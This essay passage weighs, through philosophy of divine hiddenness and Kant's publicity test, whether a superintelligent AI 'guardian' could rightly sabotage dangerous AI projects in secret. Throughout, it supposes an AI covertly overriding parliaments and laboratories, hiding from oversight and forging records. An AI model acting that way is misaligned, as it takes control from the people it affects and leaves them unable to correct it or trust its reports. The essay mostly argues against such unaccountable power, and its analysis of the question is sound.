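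Murray's argument has other defenders, including Richard Swinburne and Robert McKim, and Kraay lists several critics in *The Problem of Divine Hiddenness*. One of them, Lovering (2004), objects in *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance* that ignorance can ruin moral choice as thoroughly as coercion does. Some people conclude from God's silence that there is no God and therefore no right or wrong. They may be mistaken through no fault of their own, but they cannot set out to do good if they think there is no such thing. Spiegel replies that God could have given everyone a conscience, so that they would know right from wrong without knowing who gave it to them. Conscience would be some help to a guardian too, because a biologist can know without being told that spreading plague is wrong, but an engineer could not work out from conscience how many chips are too many.

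Lovering also doubts that obedience would be the only reasonable response to a God whose existence was obvious. People might refuse commands they thought evil, or resist because they objected to being coerced, as some slaves have done at the cost of their lives. A declared guardian should expect some opponents whom no threat would stop.

Firm belief doesn't seem to compel people as strongly as Murray's argument requires, either. The philosopher Stephen Maitzen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God*, notes that at least 95% of people in Saudi Arabia believe in God, against at most 5% in Thailand. He argues that Thais are hardly twenty times likelier than Saudis to need protection from coercion. It is also hard to believe that Saudis have lost the ability to do wrong. In the games with coins and cups, players who feared their god more were only slightly fairer.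 Murray could answer that hell is a long way off. The threat from a declared guardian that wrecked laboratories within a week would feel much more like the robber's.

Tegmark's protector god also preserves people's feeling of freedom but not their ability to govern themselves. Suppose a parliament votes to fund a large AI project and an unknown guardian makes it fail. The voters blame the minister, elect the opposition and pay for a second attempt, which also fails. The process looks democratic, but the voters are punishing the wrong people and debating a decision that is no longer theirs. If the guardian had declared itself, they would at least know which decisions they could still make.

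### Rules without a named enforcer

People who suspected that a guardian existed would have to guess where its red line was, so an engineer could lose years of work for breaking an unannounced rule.

The best reply is that people can know a rule without knowing who enforces it. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 and has no inspectors, so a hidden guardian could enforce it without inventing a law. Governments could agree on a similar limit for AI projects. This would deal with much of the unfairness if people really wrote the rules. If the guardian had secretly steered the negotiations, people would be obeying its rules while believing the rules were their own.

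Published rules would also do little to deter violations if nobody expected them to be enforced. People would know what was prohibited but not what the penalty was, so a government that broke the convention expecting a diplomatic protest might instead lose a laboratory.

A legislature could go further and authorise a secret guardian. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) argues that this practice can be acceptable if people have publicly debated the grounds for it and there are procedural checks. A law could similarly permit a guardian to enforce certain limits, forbid officials to say whether one existed, and let a few judges inspect its work. That would be far more legitimate than a guardian that answered to nobody. But the guardian could never be completely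 secret, because everyone who read the law would suspect that it existed.

People who comply also need to believe that compliance will keep them safe. Suppose a company abandons a dangerous AI project and starts a medical one. Its equipment will still sometimes break down, and if the company suspects a guardian, it will not know whether it has broken another rule. A declared guardian could say which failures it had caused, but a suspected one could only leave harmless work alone and wait for people to notice. That might take years, because harmless work often goes wrong anyway. An unknown guardian avoids this problem because nobody is trying to obey it.

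### Impostors, mistakes and exposure

Anyone can claim to speak for a guardian that never speaks. A criminal could demand money in its name, and a government that had sabotaged a rival could hint that the guardian was responsible. This would harm the guardian as well as the victims. If 19 out of every 20 warnings in its name were fake, even somebody certain that the guardian existed would give a genuine warning only a 5% chance of being real. With the earlier threshold of 10%, that person would ignore it.

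The guardian could mark its messages with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. A signature shows only that two messages came from the same sender, so to prove its identity the guardian would also have to do something no impostor could, such as announcing the day on which the same fault would strike sealed laboratories in several countries. If it did that publicly, it would effectively have declared itself. If it did that privately, only the recipients could recognise an impostor. A declared guardian could publish its signature and disown fake messages.

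Impostors could not exploit the reputation of a guardian nobody knew about, but nobody could appeal against its mistakes either. Suppose that for every 10 dangerous projects there are 10,000 harmless ones that look somewhat similar. A guardian that stopped all the dangerous ones and wrongly stopped 1% of the others would end 110 projects, 100 of them harmless. The people who ran those 100 could explain their work to a declared guardian, but if the guardian were unknown they would blame bad luck, and it might go on making the same mistake for decades.

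Defenders of a hidden guardian could say that a superintelligence would make far fewer errors than any human court, and that the power to switch it off would go to the people it most needed to restrain. Both points have some merit. But an AI with the wrong aims would not count the results of those aims as errors, so greater intelligence would not correct them. Developers can't yet confirm the aims of today's much weaker models. Openness would only let people know there was something to complain about. It wouldn't guarantee an appeal, since a benevolent dictator could publish its rules and ignore every complaint.

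A guardian could not count on staying hidden, because the small risks of each intervention add up. Exposure would do the most damage to the guardian that had hidden best. Once people had found it, they would wonder about its role in every election, accident and market crash of the past few decades, including those it had nothing to do with. A health agency that had taken credit for 30 years without an engineered pandemic could no longer say whether its inspections had ever worked.

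Something similar happened on a tiny scale in 1967, when it became clear that the CIA had secretly been funding *Encounter*, a respected London magazine. Stephen Spender, one of its editors, resigned, saying he had not known. The articles were the same as before, but readers now had reason to wonder why the magazine had printed them. If a guardian were exposed, people would have the same doubt about far more important institutions.

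People might forgive a guardian that could show it had saved millions of lives. It could keep a record of what it had done and choose when to reveal itself, as de Klerk chose when to reveal South Africa's bombs. But inspectors believed South Africa partly because they could check its records. A superintelligence could presumably forge any record, so people might reasonably refuse to believe even a true one.

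### Is it ever right to protect people in secret?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is "incompatible with publicity". This test allows secrecy about details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on publicity gives the example of a police operation against the mafia. The operation would be useless if the police announced the date, but that does not make it unjust.

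A guardian could therefore hide each of its interventions and still pass, if it could publish the general principle that it sabotages dangerous projects. Publishing the principle might even help a guardian that is already suspected, because it would make the threat clearer, but it would start a search for an unknown guardian, which full concealment is meant to prevent.

But if failing the test only means that publicity would defeat the policy, the powerful can pass it too easily. Kant says that a ruler with irresistible power can openly threaten rebels with death, because the announcement does the ruler no harm, and a guardian with such power could likewise announce any policy. Kant treats his test as a way to recognise injustice, so passing it does not make a policy just. Still, a very powerful guardian has a poor excuse for secrecy, since it could announce its policy without harm to itself.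 Zinkin (2016), in *Making the Ideal Real*, reads Kant more strictly and finds in his work a duty not to keep one's maxims secret, even when dealing with evil.

The political philosopher John Rawls also required publicity. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the members of a well-ordered society all accept the same principles of justice and know that the others accept them too. This is close to common knowledge, which a silent guardian would prevent. A public treaty could supply part of it, but citizens would still not know how their society really worked.

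Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, took the opposite view. Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness they produce, and in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) Sidgwick argued that some actions are right only if they stay secret. For example, a lie might do good once, but if everybody thought such lies were legitimate, the general feeling against lying would weaken. Sidgwick thought people should keep this doctrine fairly secret too. The philosopher Bernard Williams called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, who could rule people by principles they kept secret from them.

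In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that if consequences decide what is right, it must sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend. In his reply, *Publicity in morality*, Brad Hooker acknowledges that they see strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. Eggleston sides with them in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (2013) and finds the usual arguments for requiring publicity unsuccessful.

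Much of this debate is about moral theories rather than rulers. Cholbi, in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, defines an esoteric theory as one that, if true, gives some people good reason not to believe it or rely on it. Someone could accept that such a theory might be true and still insist on knowing who governs them. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view applies directly to a hidden guardian, because they allow that secrecy can make an action right.

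The case for a hidden guardian is weak unless somebody can establish that the guardian is benevolent. Suppose ten developers are each convinced that they have built a good one, and only one is right. If all ten let their systems act in secret, the world gets nine dangerous hidden powers along with one protector. Outsiders would have to inspect the systems to tell them apart, and they can't inspect a system they don't know exists. A consequentialist can correctly say that the good guardian's actions would still be right even if nobody could check, but that gives nobody else a reason to build one or to trust it.

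In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying that "every frontier lab should be willing" to make the same commitment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

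This commitment counts against any guardian that people cannot correct or remove, even one that announces itself and does only good. The commitment is only a statement of intent so far. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on superintelligence without saying who would check that labs obeyed them or what would happen to labs that did not. A guardian could enforce such limits, but if it answered to nobody, people would already have lost the control that Altman and Brockman want to keep.
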